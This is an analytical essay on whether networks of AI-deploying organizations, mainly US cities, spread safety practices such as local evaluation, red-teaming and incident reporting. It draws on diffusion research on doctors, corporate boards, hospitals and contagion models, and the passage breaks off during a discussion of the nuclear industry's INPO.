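# Do practitioner networks spread safety practices among organizations that deploy AI?

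## AI deployers, their networks and the question of what they spread

Most organizations that use artificial intelligence, including cities, government departments, hospitals, banks and other companies, buy or subscribe to systems built by outside suppliers. They must decide where to use these systems, what to check beforehand and what to do when something goes wrong. The staff who make these decisions have begun to form networks across organizations to trade templates, advice and experience. It is unclear what members learn from one another. They may pick up cautious habits, such as testing a system before use or reporting its failures, or they may mostly learn that everyone else is adopting AI and that they ought to catch up.

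Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. One of them, an IT director, asked a vendor for basic information about how well its model performed, and the vendor replied that this was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any such purchase and had a policy against accepting such answers, so she declined to buy. Officials in other cities also met vendors who withheld information, but they had no authority to refuse, and many of those purchases went ahead.

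Suppose one of those officials calls a counterpart in another city before the next purchase and asks what to do. A helpful counterpart might send a policy like the one in Rebecca's city, along with the questions to ask the vendor. They might instead, or as well, say that they bought the tool in the spring, that staff like it and that the mayor got good press out of it.

### What a deployer can and cannot test

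A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, usually a system that someone else built. Local governments have little choice but to be deployers. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Other firms often stand between the original developer and the deployer. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* describes an October 2024 workshop held jointly with the benchmarking group MLCommons. Participants distinguished the companies that train models from those that fine-tune them, host them or build them into products, and concluded that each needs its own kind of testing.

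Developers have a great advantage over deployers in their access to the model. Their engineers can examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), run standard tests as soon as training ends, and keep some test questions private so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Deployers get almost none of this access. Vendors refused to give weights or training data to the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed, and some would not even break down their accuracy figures by demographic group. When a tool was behind a paywall, the city had to sign a contract before its staff could try it, and several officials regretted the terms once harms had appeared in use.

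Deployers have access to the setting where a system will be used, including their own records, staff, and residents or patients. Vendors in the study measured performance on their own datasets, and a system may not do as well on anyone else's. Local evaluation means testing the system on the deployer's data and in the deployer's setting, without relying on the vendor's results. One large city wanted to know whether a gunshot detection system it had bought was still working. The vendor offered neither results nor a method, so city staff had to devise their own metrics. Such tests need repeating because suppliers keep updating the models underneath their products. The workshop participants recommended continuous retesting for firms that build models into products, and a city that buys from such a firm faces the same problem.

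Buyers also need a standard for judging performance figures. A privacy manager in the study described asking vendors for figures and having no idea whether they were good. Planning Magazine recommends that cities set performance thresholds for the particular use before they sign anything. In its example, a subcontractor uses AI to grade the condition of every street in a metropolitan area, to guide spending from a bond issue. An overall accuracy figure would be of limited use there. Staff would have to decide in advance how many streets the system may misgrade. It also matters whether the errors cluster in certain neighborhoods.

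Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military and cybersecurity work. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, and found that most exercises with generative AI follow four steps. Organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behavior, usually by typing prompts, and analyze the results to fix the faults and test later models. For example, before a city opens a chatbot to residents, its housing and benefits staff could spend a day asking it misleading questions and trying to extract personal data.

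Singh and colleagues consider prompting valuable but too narrow, because it leaves out the organization that built the model and the society in which people use it. A deployer can examine the social setting, for instance by asking who reads the chatbot's transcripts and what happens to a resident who acts on a wrong answer. It has less control over repairs because it usually can't retrain the model, but it can narrow the use, warn the vendor or drop the product. Deployers also face little legal pressure in this area, since the duty of adversarial testing that Singh and colleagues describe in the EU's AI Act falls on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A city that red-teams a purchased chatbot is therefore less likely to be meeting a legal duty than following a safety norm, meaning a shared expectation that a responsible organization takes a given precaution.

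Incident reporting means recording an AI failure or near miss and telling people who can learn from it. A deployer's staff may report to their own colleagues, to the vendor or to other deployers. Some cities have adopted contract language from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments, that requires vendors to prepare an incident response plan, remedy incidents and let the city monitor performance. Within a deployer, an IT office may not know which tools staff use, which makes it hard to collect reports on them. One IT leader told Johnson and colleagues about an employee who had used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and might have exposed residents' information. The same official knew little about purchases below a certain dollar amount, which departments could make at their own discretion.

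### Communities and networks of practice

A practitioner network is a group of people who do similar work in different organizations and exchange advice, documents and experience, with little or no power to compel one another. Many official AI networks call themselves "communities of practice", a term that the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger coined while studying apprenticeship. They found that apprentices learn mostly from journeymen and more advanced apprentices, and only partly from the master. They used the term for the whole group around the apprentice.

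Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner (2015), in *Introduction to communities of practice*, define a community of practice by three elements. Its members share a domain of interest, they interact and help one another, and over time they build up a shared stock of stories, tools and ways of handling recurring problems. Their opening example is a group of public-sector internal auditors from Eastern Europe and Central Asia, who after seven years were holding their 34th meeting and had written manuals that they felt their profession lacked. Members' typical requests to one another include asking for a document to adapt and asking how other countries do something, to make a better case to their own ministry. Both requests would be familiar to anyone in AI governance.

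However, calling a network a community of practice guarantees little about it. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner mention websites that are called communities of practice but have nobody on them. Cox compared four founding works on the idea and found that they differ markedly in what they mean by community, learning and power. Cox thinks this vagueness partly explains why so many people have been able to reuse the term for their own purposes.

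Brown and Duguid (2000), in *Knowledge and Organization*, proposed the term "network of practice" for large, thinly connected groups. Most members will never meet or even hear of one another, yet they can share a good deal of knowledge because they do similar work. Brown and Duguid give Xerox's 24,000 technical representatives as one example. Their explanation rests on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Documents convey the first kind of knowledge, but readers can use it only if they already have enough of the second, which they get by doing the work.

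A network could spread a vendor questionnaire to hundreds of cities while very few of them learn to use it. Brown and Duguid quote an account of a similar difficulty in physics, where a scientist tries to copy a colleague's gravity-wave detector. Success might depend on how the colleague glued the parts, and the colleague may forget to mention that the technician always weighs them down with a copy of *Physical Review*. Management practices also have to be fitted to local conditions. The privacy manager who could not interpret performance figures already had the questions but lacked the judgment to read the answers, and shared documents are a poor way to pass on that judgment.

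The kind of practice members share also affects what a network spreads. One privacy specialist in the study by Johnson and colleagues attributed her habit of asking vendors about training data and consent to her organization's "privacy lens." Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favorably of "smart city" and policing technology. A network of privacy officers would probably pass on different things than a network of innovation officers, even if their members came from the same cities.

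### Why organizations come to resemble one another

Organizational sociologists have a familiar account of how practices become standard. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations are so alike in form and practice, and identified three kinds of pressure that make them so. The article became the most cited in the history of the *American Sociological Review*, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*.

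Coercive pressure comes from rules and from dependence on others, as when a city publishes an AI policy because its state legislature ordered it to. Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others when nobody is sure what to do. For example, a city that has never written an AI policy might adapt a neighbor's. Such copying seems common. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* covers an analysis of public policy documents from 21 cities and counties, and reports a trend of drawing on other governments' documents. Normative pressure comes from professional standards, such as a belief among privacy officers that any competent colleague asks where the training data came from.

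A practitioner network has almost no coercive power, so any influence it has must come mainly through imitation and professional standards. Neither inherently favors caution. A mayor who copies another mayor's chatbot and a city attorney who copies another city's contract clause are both responding to uncertainty by doing what a peer did.

Organizations can also adopt similar formal structures without changing how they work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations gain legitimacy by adopting structures that society regards as proper, whether or not those structures help with the work. When a structure conflicts with the work, an organization can keep the structure formally while working differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. For example, a city could require an expert review of every AI tool while its departments keep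 buying cheap AI subscriptions with purchasing cards and nobody checks.

Meyer and Rowan's argument applies particularly to evaluation, which can uncover facts that embarrass an organization. Organizations that depend on legitimacy therefore have reason to minimize it or make it ceremonial. Their examples are hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. They expected the problem to be worst where outputs are hard to appraise, as in schools and government bureaucracies. On this account, the local evaluation of AI in government is the kind of practice that organizations would adopt in name first. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard all this as fraud, though. People who have publicly committed to a structure may work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and an AI policy that began as a gesture might still end up binding staff.

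### What to expect of a network

One good reason to expect networks to spread caution is that they let organizations reuse each other's work. Precautions take time and expertise, which small deployers lack. The first organization to develop a contract clause or a test does most of the work, and the next can adapt the result with much less effort. A procurement specialist in the study by Johnson and colleagues said she didn't really know what the risks of working with AI were, and felt she was failing at her job if she could not protect the city from them. A list of questions from a more experienced colleague would help her a lot.

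Networks can also lead professionals to expect a precaution of one another, which makes it easier for an official to defend when superiors want to move faster. And a vendor that hears the same question from fifty cities has some reason to prepare an answer. The early evidence on this last point is discouraging. Vendors often cited intellectual property and refused to fill in even standard questionnaires, and Johnson and colleagues doubted that governments' power as purchasers would be enough to discipline the market.

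One reason to expect networks to spread mainly enthusiasm is that people are more willing to talk about successes than failures. Officials whose projects went well have good reason to present them at conferences, while those whose projects failed may be embarrassed, may have lawyers advising silence, and may still have years left on the contract. Johnson and colleagues found that city employees needed shared contacts before they would speak openly, and the researchers kept people and cities anonymous. In a small group whose members trust one another, people might admit to failures that they would never mention at a conference, so this reluctance is a problem more for large public events than for networks in general.

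Vendors also pay for some of what practitioner networks publish. *AI at the Local Level*, from ICMA, an association of city and county managers, is labeled as sponsored content from Tyler Technologies, which sells software to local governments. It presents Tyler's own survey of 109 public-sector leaders, in which 67 percent named internal efficiency or automation as a top priority for the next 12 to 18 months. The survey may be accurate, but a company with products to sell chose the questions, and managers read the results in a publication of their own professional body. In Johnson and colleagues' study, sales representatives already had considerable influence over how officials understood AI, largely through product demonstrations.

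A network might also spread caution and enthusiasm together. The U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026), which grew out of a year of workshops with Google, is an example. Mayors at the workshops repeatedly asked for real examples from their peers that were easy to deploy, secure and effective. The Conference advises them to set up a governance team, adopt an AI use policy, insist on owning the city's raw data, begin with low-risk projects and have a person verify what the AI produces. In the same chapter, its chief executive, Tom Cochran, tells them to "just start" and not to wait for the perfect moment. The Conference also recommends giving staff a protected space for experiments, partly to overcome their resistance and their worry that they are not allowed to use AI.

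In this advice, the Conference treats caution as a step toward adoption. It suggests that cities can take on riskier projects, with human review, once staff are familiar with the tools. This could improve safety if employees would otherwise use free tools without telling anyone. But the precautions could also serve mainly to reassure people. The Conference's five steps for a governance framework are to assemble a team, define principles, assess the city's readiness, draft the framework and consult the community. None of them involves testing whether a particular system works. Checking whether the precautions ever delay or prevent a deployment would show whether they do more than reassure.

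### Four levels of evidence

Evidence about a network's influence comes at four levels, each closer than the last to an AI system's effects on people.

| Level | What counts as evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | A city joins a network and sends staff to its meetings | Whether anyone does anything differently |
| Documents adopted | The city puts a shared questionnaire or contract clause into its own rules | Whether staff use it, and for which purchases |
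| Practices carried out | Staff test a system, red-team it or report an incident | Whether a bad result has consequences |
| Deployments changed | The city alters, delays or stops a deployment because of what staff found | Whether the network had anything to do with it |

Networks can most easily count members and downloads, but neither count can establish whether networks spread safety practices. Members may have differed from non-members before they joined. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, employees of smaller cities were less likely to know that peer networks existed. If members turn out to have better AI policies, the reason may simply be that large cities with privacy staff are the ones that join. Johnson and colleagues also report that their own conversations with officials often prompted cities to join AI networks and revise their procurement practices. Anyone who later compared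 members with non-members would find better practices among the members and might credit the network for changes that the researchers had prompted.

A download is even weaker evidence than a membership, since someone may have opened the file only once. Formal adoption is better evidence, but the adopted practices can still fail to cover most purchases. Most cities in the study planned to take only selected items from the shared templates, and those items applied only when a city ran a formal solicitation or negotiated a contract. Free tools and cheap subscriptions went through neither, and a city that joined another government's existing contract often could not reopen the terms. Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI by such routes, though their sample was small and leaned toward large cities, so the proportion elsewhere is uncertain. A city could sincerely adopt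 an excellent contract clause in full and still apply it to only a small minority of the AI its staff use.

Practice is harder to fake, but it can still have no effect. In some cities, the staff who reviewed AI systems had no power over the final decision, and systems that failed to meet the city's standards went into use anyway. Changes to deployments, such as Rebecca's refusal, therefore matter most. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. A third rewrote its rules for an autonomous drone after the vendor disclosed the system's limits, to keep it out of places where it was inaccurate.

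Several cities in the study turned down AI systems because they cost too much, so a stopped purchase is not evidence of a safety norm unless someone recorded safety as the reason. Cities also rarely announce the products they decide not to buy, so a lack of published cases is only weak evidence that a network has no effect.

The account of Rebecca's refusal doesn't show whether a network influenced her city's policy. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner concede that nobody can attribute an outcome to a community of practice with complete certainty, but they think an evaluator can build a good case by tracing how members change what they do. For an AI network, the evaluator would need to find a question that an official got from a colleague elsewhere and put to a vendor, the vendor's answer, and a decision that changed because of that answer.

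## What studies of organizations show about how practices spread

Researchers were trying to measure how professionals influence one another long before any city bought AI. They could usually find out who knew whom and when each person adopted a new practice, but it was much harder to show that one person had influenced another. Colleagues read the same journals and meet the same salespeople, so they may act alike without affecting one another. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Each is reacting to the rain and would do the same alone.

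### Doctors, colleagues and drug salesmen

In *Medical Innovation* (1966), the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel traced how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities after its launch in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. The team then used prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Doctors with many ties to colleagues adopted it earlier, and adoption among them accelerated as if each adopter were persuading others. Sociologists came to cite the study as a classic example of social contagion, in which people are more likely to adopt something when those around them have.

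The data didn't show conclusively whom the doctors were following. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) compared two explanations: doctors might follow the colleagues they talked to, or they might keep up with doctors in a similar position who competed with them for standing. Burt found more evidence for competition than for conversation, though the effect was small. The distinction also matters for AI practitioner networks, since a city might buy a chatbot because a rival city has one, without having spoken to anyone there.

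Both possibilities assume that doctors were reacting to other doctors. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) examined the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, which launched the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also advertised in national, state and county medical journals and sent salesmen to practically every doctor. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman said, using the brand name. Doctors also had little uncertainty for colleagues to resolve, because the drug belonged to a familiar family of antibiotics, had fewer side effects than its rivals and cost patients the same, and they could soon see whether it had worked.

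Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month. Their model included the doctor's age, journal subscriptions and attitude to science, and the share of relevant colleagues who had already adopted the drug. Without marketing in the model, they reproduced the classic result that a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to adopters had two to three times the odds of adopting as a doctor with none. They then added the number of advertising pages that Lederle and its competitors had bought in three widely read medical magazines, with the effect of each month's pages fading by a quarter per month. With advertising included, the peer effect was no longer statistically significant on any of the four measures they tried.

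This reanalysis is also limited, because Van den Bulte and Lilien had no record of which salesmen visited which doctors. Their measure of marketing is therefore the same for every doctor in a given month. It rose over time along with the number of adopters, which makes it hard to separate the effect of marketing from the influence of colleagues. Their firmer result is that within any one month, doctors with many adopting colleagues were not significantly more likely to start using the drug than doctors with few. They concede that they could have missed subtler influence, especially if advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues helped them decide.

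The original interviews suggest that salesmen mattered more in making adopters aware of the drug, and colleagues mattered more in the decision to adopt it. Among 87 adopters, 52 percent had first heard of the drug from a salesman and 10 percent from a colleague. When asked for their last source before adoption, only 5 percent named a salesman, while 28 percent named a colleague, the most common answer.

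Peer influence is easier to find where a product is riskier. Iyengar and colleagues (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a later prescription drug and did find contagion between doctors after controlling for marketing. Its strength depended on how much a doctor's colleague prescribed the drug and on whether the doctor receiving the advice saw themselves as an opinion leader. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Lee (2015), in *Social Contagion in New Product Trial and Repeat*, found that well-connected doctors influenced whether others first prescribed a drug, while immediate colleagues influenced whether they kept prescribing it. If AI testing is similar, an admired official in another city might persuade someone to run a first test, but whether they run another could depend on their immediate colleagues.

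Vendor marketing could therefore also explain why members of an AI network buy similar products. Suppose thirty cities belong to a network and twenty of them buy a meeting transcription tool within a year. Members may have recommended it to one another, but the vendor's sales staff may also have called on all thirty. An evaluator would need to find out when the vendor approached each city, then compare cities approached in the same month to see whether those with more contacts among earlier buyers bought sooner.

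Marketing is less likely to explain the spread of cautious practices, since few vendors gain when customers test their products hard, although firms that sell testing or compliance software do. Other outside events, such as a new state law or a widely reported failure, could also lead many cities to write AI policies at about the same time, whether or not they belonged to a network.

### Takeover defenses and shared directors

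Company boards provide evidence about ties between organizations, whereas the tetracycline data concerned ties between individuals. A director who sits on two boards can tell one what the other company has done. In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve used such ties to compare two defenses that large American companies adopted during a wave of hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy stock cheaply once a hostile bidder has acquired a certain stake, which makes the takeover far more expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

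Davis and Greve examined when companies adopted two takeover defenses, poison pills and golden parachutes, and whether companies that shared directors with them or were located near them had already done so. Poison pills spread quickly through shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly among companies near one another.

The difference in speed partly reflects the shape of the two networks. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) describes a small group of people who sat on many boards throughout the twentieth century, linking nearly every major company to every other within a few steps. Geographic networks were much sparser. Davis and Greve also thought it mattered how legitimate a practice seemed to the people who had to approve it. Directors could defend a pill to one another as protection for the company, whereas a parachute looked more like a favor to its executives.

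The two practices spread by different routes even though the same companies faced the same threat in both cases. Something similar is likely in AI. Mayors meet other mayors at national conferences, while a procurement officer may mostly call colleagues in the same state. A chatbot could therefore spread through mayors and a contract clause through procurement officers, at very different speeds, even among the same cities. The speed at which poison pills spread is also not evidence of their merit, since directors passed them on even though many investors objected that pills protected managers from shareholders.

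Davis's earlier study, from 1991, covered poison pills alone, and the first tie to an earlier adopter made the largest difference. According to Chu and Davis, a company that shared a director with one earlier adopter adopted at a rate about 60 percent higher than a company with no such tie. Ties to three earlier adopters more than doubled the rate, and ties to six raised it to about 2.5 times that of a company with none.

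These figures may be subject to a version of the umbrella problem. Companies took advice on takeovers from a fairly small set of law firms and investment banks, and companies that shared directors may also have shared advisers. Those advisers could have caused some of what looks like influence between boards.

A network can also lose its capacity to spread practices while it still formally exists. In 1974, more than 90 people sat on five or more major American boards. By 2012, only one person sat on five boards of companies in the S&P 500 index. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors and analysts had begun to regard directors with many board seats as overstretched, and boards stopped seeking them out. Chu and Davis simulated the spread of poison pills through the board ties of 1982 and of 2010, assuming that each tie had the same influence as in the 1980s. Halfway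 through the simulation, half of the companies still without a pill had links to three or more adopters under the 1982 ties, compared with a fifth under the 2010 ties. By the end, 62 percent of companies had a pill under the 1982 ties and 50 percent under the 2010 ties.

A few people with many ties had connected much of the corporate network. An AI network whose meetings depend on three or four energetic officials could be just as fragile, and its membership list would not show the damage if they left.

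### Quality management in hospitals

A board can adopt a poison pill by voting for it, but total quality management, a method that hospitals borrowed from manufacturing, takes much more work. Staff have to collect data on their own errors and delays, form teams to find the causes, and keep changing how they work. Of the practices in these studies, total quality management is the closest to local evaluation of AI.

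Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to study what their total quality management programs consisted of. They compared each hospital's mix of practices with the usual mix among adopters and examined how the programs affected efficiency and legitimacy. Early adopters tended to fit the method to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy instead.

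Early adopters with ties to other hospitals were more likely to customize the program, presumably because staff could compare notes on what suited their own problems. Later adopters with such ties were more likely to conform to what other hospitals did. By then, a manager could see what a respectable program looked like elsewhere and copy it without working out what it was for. The same network could therefore help some members solve problems while helping others only appear to solve them. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, raises a similar concern.

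Late adoption may not itself make a program worse. Nobody assigned hospitals to adopt early or late, so those that moved first may have been better managed, or may have had the problems that the method was good at solving, and those that came later may have had less to gain. Standard versions also have advantages for some safety practices. If every hospital rewrites an incident form to suit itself, nobody can combine the reports. An organization that customizes a test may also do so by taking out the hard parts.

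The findings suggest that, in an AI network, counting the members who changed a shared questionnaire and could explain why would be more informative than counting all those who adopted it. The officials who draft the questionnaire have to argue about what each question is for, but those who download it later get the questions without that reasoning.

Organizations copy quality programs partly because they hear mostly good things about them. *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* (Zbaracki 1998, as summarized on AcaWiki) used in-depth interviews in several organizations to compare the talk about quality management with the practice. Managers heard success stories, built their own programs around them, and then filtered their experience into new success stories. The general impression could become too favorable without anyone lying. Officials' reluctance to present failed AI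 projects could create the same cycle, for governance projects as well as chatbots.

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar, extended this kind of argument to populations of organizations. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), he criticized the usual assumption that organizations adopt innovations because they work. He argued that when uncertain managers imitate others, useless techniques can spread and useful ones can disappear. He distinguished fads, in which organizations copy one another, from fashions, in which they follow outsiders such as consultants and business schools. In *Management Fashion* (1996), he described these outsiders as competing to persuade managers that their techniques are rational and new. Because they need new techniques to promote, each fashion tends to pass.

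Consultants can sell an AI governance framework as readily as a chatbot. If a governance practice is a fashion, staff are likely to neglect it once attention moves elsewhere. Researchers could not distinguish a fashion from a lasting practice with a single survey taken at the height of interest. They would have to return some years later to see whether anyone was still following the practice.

### Practices that need several contacts

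One contact made a difference in Davis's data on poison pills, but for some practices it may do almost nothing. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Centola and Macy distinguish simple contagions, which a person can catch from a single source, from complex contagions, which require contact with two or more. A football score is a simple contagion because anyone who has heard it once can pass it on, while joining a risky protest is more likely to be complex. The sources for a complex contagion have to be different people, so hearing from the same enthusiast five times counts as one contact.

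Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people might need several sources:

- The practice may pay off only when others have it too.
- It may not be credible until several people vouch for it.
- It may seem illegitimate until enough respectable people do it.
- Excitement may build up in a group that a single person could not produce.

The first three could easily apply to a city considering whether to demand test results from AI vendors. A city that makes this demand alone may lose its bidders. Its lawyers may want evidence that the clause has worked elsewhere, and its departments may think the idea eccentric until they hear of others doing it.

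Which networks can spread a practice depends greatly on whether an organization needs one contact or two to have adopted it first. In a simple example, twelve agencies form a ring, numbered 1 to 12 like the hours on a clock. Each agency has ties to the two nearest on either side, so agency 3 talks to agencies 1, 2, 4 and 5. An agency can adopt an easy practice once one of its contacts has, and a demanding practice once two have. In each round, every agency with enough adopters among its contacts adopts the practice.

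If agencies 1 and 2 adopt first, the easy practice spreads to agencies 3, 4, 11 and 12 in the first round, because each has a tie to at least one adopter. It reaches four more in the second round and the last two in the third. The demanding practice spreads only to agencies 3 and 12 in the first round, because only they have ties to both first adopters. It then spreads by one agency on each side per round, taking five rounds in total to reach everyone.

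If the first adopters are instead agencies 1 and 7, on opposite sides of the ring, the easy practice spreads from both and reaches every agency in two rounds. The demanding practice never spreads, because no other agency ever has more than one contact that has adopted it. Agencies 2, 3, 11 and 12 are tied to agency 1 but not to agency 7, and the agencies around 7 are likewise tied to only one of the two.

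A long tie across the ring also affects the two practices differently. If the first adopters are again side by side, as agencies 1 and 2, and a tie is added between agencies 1 and 7, the easy practice reaches everyone in two rounds instead of three. The demanding practice still takes five rounds, because agency 7 hears from agency 1 at the start but has to wait for the practice to spread around the ring to a second agency it has ties with.

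| First adopters | Easy practice (one contact) | Demanding practice (two contacts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
| On opposite sides | 2 rounds | Never spreads |
| Side by side, with one added tie across the ring | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |

A pilot program would have a better chance of spreading a demanding practice if its organizer recruited two or three cities that share many contacts, rather than one city from each state. Recruiting one city per state would give wide coverage and be a good way to spread an announcement, but each pilot city's neighbors might know only one adopter.

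Centola and Macy explain the general pattern by the width of the bridge between two groups, meaning the number of ties between them. On a ring, a practice that needs *a* contacts requires a bridge of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties. The first agency on the far side needs *a* ties to adopters. The next can count the first among its contacts, so it needs only *a* − 1 ties to the original group, and so on down to one. A practice that needs one contact can therefore cross on a single tie, but one that needs two contacts requires three ties, and one that needs four requires ten. Acquaintances in distant places usually provide only one tie.

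They then simulated larger networks, including a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbors each, and replaced a growing share of the local ties with random ones. Easy practices spread faster the more random ties there were. A moderate number of random ties also helped practices that needed two contacts, but once about a tenth of the ties were random, these practices almost always died out near where they started. For practices that needed three contacts, the limit was about 3 percent.

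Well-connected individuals did not remove the problem. Centola and Macy reason that a manager with many contacts will hear of an innovation early but will also know many people who have not adopted it, and so may be slower to adopt it. Even if the manager adopts it, everyone else still has only that one contact. A network has this structure when its members mostly receive a newsletter from a central organizer.

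The review chapter *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that wide bridges can also form over long distances, for instance among overlapping groups of friends on Facebook. For a network of AI practitioners, a monthly video call with the same fifteen people could provide more reinforcement than an annual conference with a thousand attendees.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on its sharp threshold, however. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, changed the rule so that organizations usually adopt a practice only after two contacts have done so, but occasionally adopt after one. This small change can reverse the conclusion, so that long ties also speed the spread of demanding practices. The occasional early adopters enlarge a local cluster until some distant organization is likely to have ties to two of its members.

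A single organization that adopts readily may be enough to spread a demanding practice. In the ring of twelve, the practice was stuck when the first adopters were at 1 and 7. If any one of their contacts adopts it after exposure to just one adopter, the entire ring follows within four more rounds.

Random ties can speed up the spread of a practice even when the chance of such an early adoption is small. For a practice that normally needs two adopting contacts, Eckles and colleagues find that the required chance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of organizations, so it is lower in larger networks. When the chance was very low in their simulations with 500 members, random ties still slowed the practice down, as Centola and Macy would have predicted. Eckles and colleagues think real behavior is usually less strict than that, since studies of social contagion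 find that a fair number of people adopt with only one adopter among their contacts. Davis's figures on poison pills also suggest this, because the first tie would have had no effect under a strict threshold.

Their result also requires that adopters rarely drop the practice. If early adopters keep dropping it, the local cluster never grows large enough. This condition may hold for buying AI but not for testing it. A city that has signed a three-year contract will probably still have the tool next year, but its testing can stop unannounced when one analyst leaves. Long ties might then be enough to spread purchases, while testing would still depend on close groups whose members notice when someone has stopped.

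### Large networks, small groups and the cost of caution

These models suggest that large, loose networks are good at spreading practices that members can adopt after hearing of them once, and that small, dense groups are better at spreading demanding ones. If using AI is easy and precautions are demanding, a big practitioner network would mostly spread AI use, and careful testing would stay within a few close groups.

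The second step of this argument assumes that organizations need more persuasion to be cautious than to adopt a new tool. Nobody has proved this, but there are reasons to believe it. A precaution takes staff time now, and its benefit is often an accident that doesn't happen, which is hard to show to a colleague. Someone can demonstrate a new tool in ten minutes. Testing also takes the kind of know-how that, as Brown and Duguid argued, documents convey poorly.

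There are also good reasons to doubt it. Centola and Macy themselves list unproven technologies as an example of complex contagions. Buying an AI system can be expensive, politically risky and embarrassing if it fails, so a cautious official might want to hear from several satisfied cities first. Declining to buy requires no such support, because it changes nothing.

Warnings may also need only one source. In the summer of 1952, before the launch of tetracycline, the American Medical Association publicly warned doctors about the side effects of a rival antibiotic, Chloromycetin. Newspapers covered the warning widely, and the Food and Drug Administration took the drug off the market for a time. Van den Bulte and Lilien report that Chloromycetin's share of the market for such antibiotics fell from 38 to 5 percent within four months and had recovered only to 10 percent a year later. Doctors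 did not have to wait for several colleagues to stop prescribing it. Practitioner networks have no such regulator, but the case shows that caution can spread very quickly when the reason for it is specific and switching is easy, as it was for doctors who could prescribe other antibiotics. A city with no substitute for its benefits system would find it harder to act on a similar warning.

Both AI use and caution probably include easy and demanding practices. Opening a free chatbot account takes a minute, while rebuilding a permit office around AI can take years. Copying an acceptable-use policy takes an afternoon, but testing a system on local records may require an analyst, a data agreement and a cooperative vendor. If so, a large network could spread chatbots and policies equally easily but have trouble spreading office redesigns and local testing. Whether the network looked cautious or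 careless would then depend on whether an observer counted policies or tests.

To choose between these two predictions, researchers would need to follow members of one network as they decide whether to adopt tools and precautions, and record how many earlier adopters each member knew before acting. The assumption about caution would gain support if cities began using a tool after knowing one earlier adopter, but ran a test of similar cost only after knowing three. The assumption would be unnecessary if cost explained the waiting in both cases.

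## Safety networks in nuclear power, chemicals and intensive care

Companies and hospitals in three hazardous fields built networks to make their members more careful well before deployers of AI began to organize. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989, and Michigan hospitals began a joint campaign against infections in intensive care in 2003. These networks had more money and staff than most AI networks are likely to get, but they are still useful for comparison because carelessness in these fields has effects that can be counted, such as pounds of toxic emissions or infected patients.

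### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by the end of that year the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each nuclear plant. The grades aren't public, but the chief executives of all the utilities see them at a closed meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. INPO also directs a training academy that integrates the training efforts of every US nuclear utility, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency with legal authority over the plants.

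The utilities had reasons to care about one another's plants, as the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. One reason was financial, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident anywhere costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. An NRC report on the act lists the potential burden of raising these contributions among the issues that matter to Congress. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC and admires INPO, argues that this arrangement made the plants insure each other and that the industry founded INPO once it grasped the danger. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A second accident could also have turned the public against every plant in the country.

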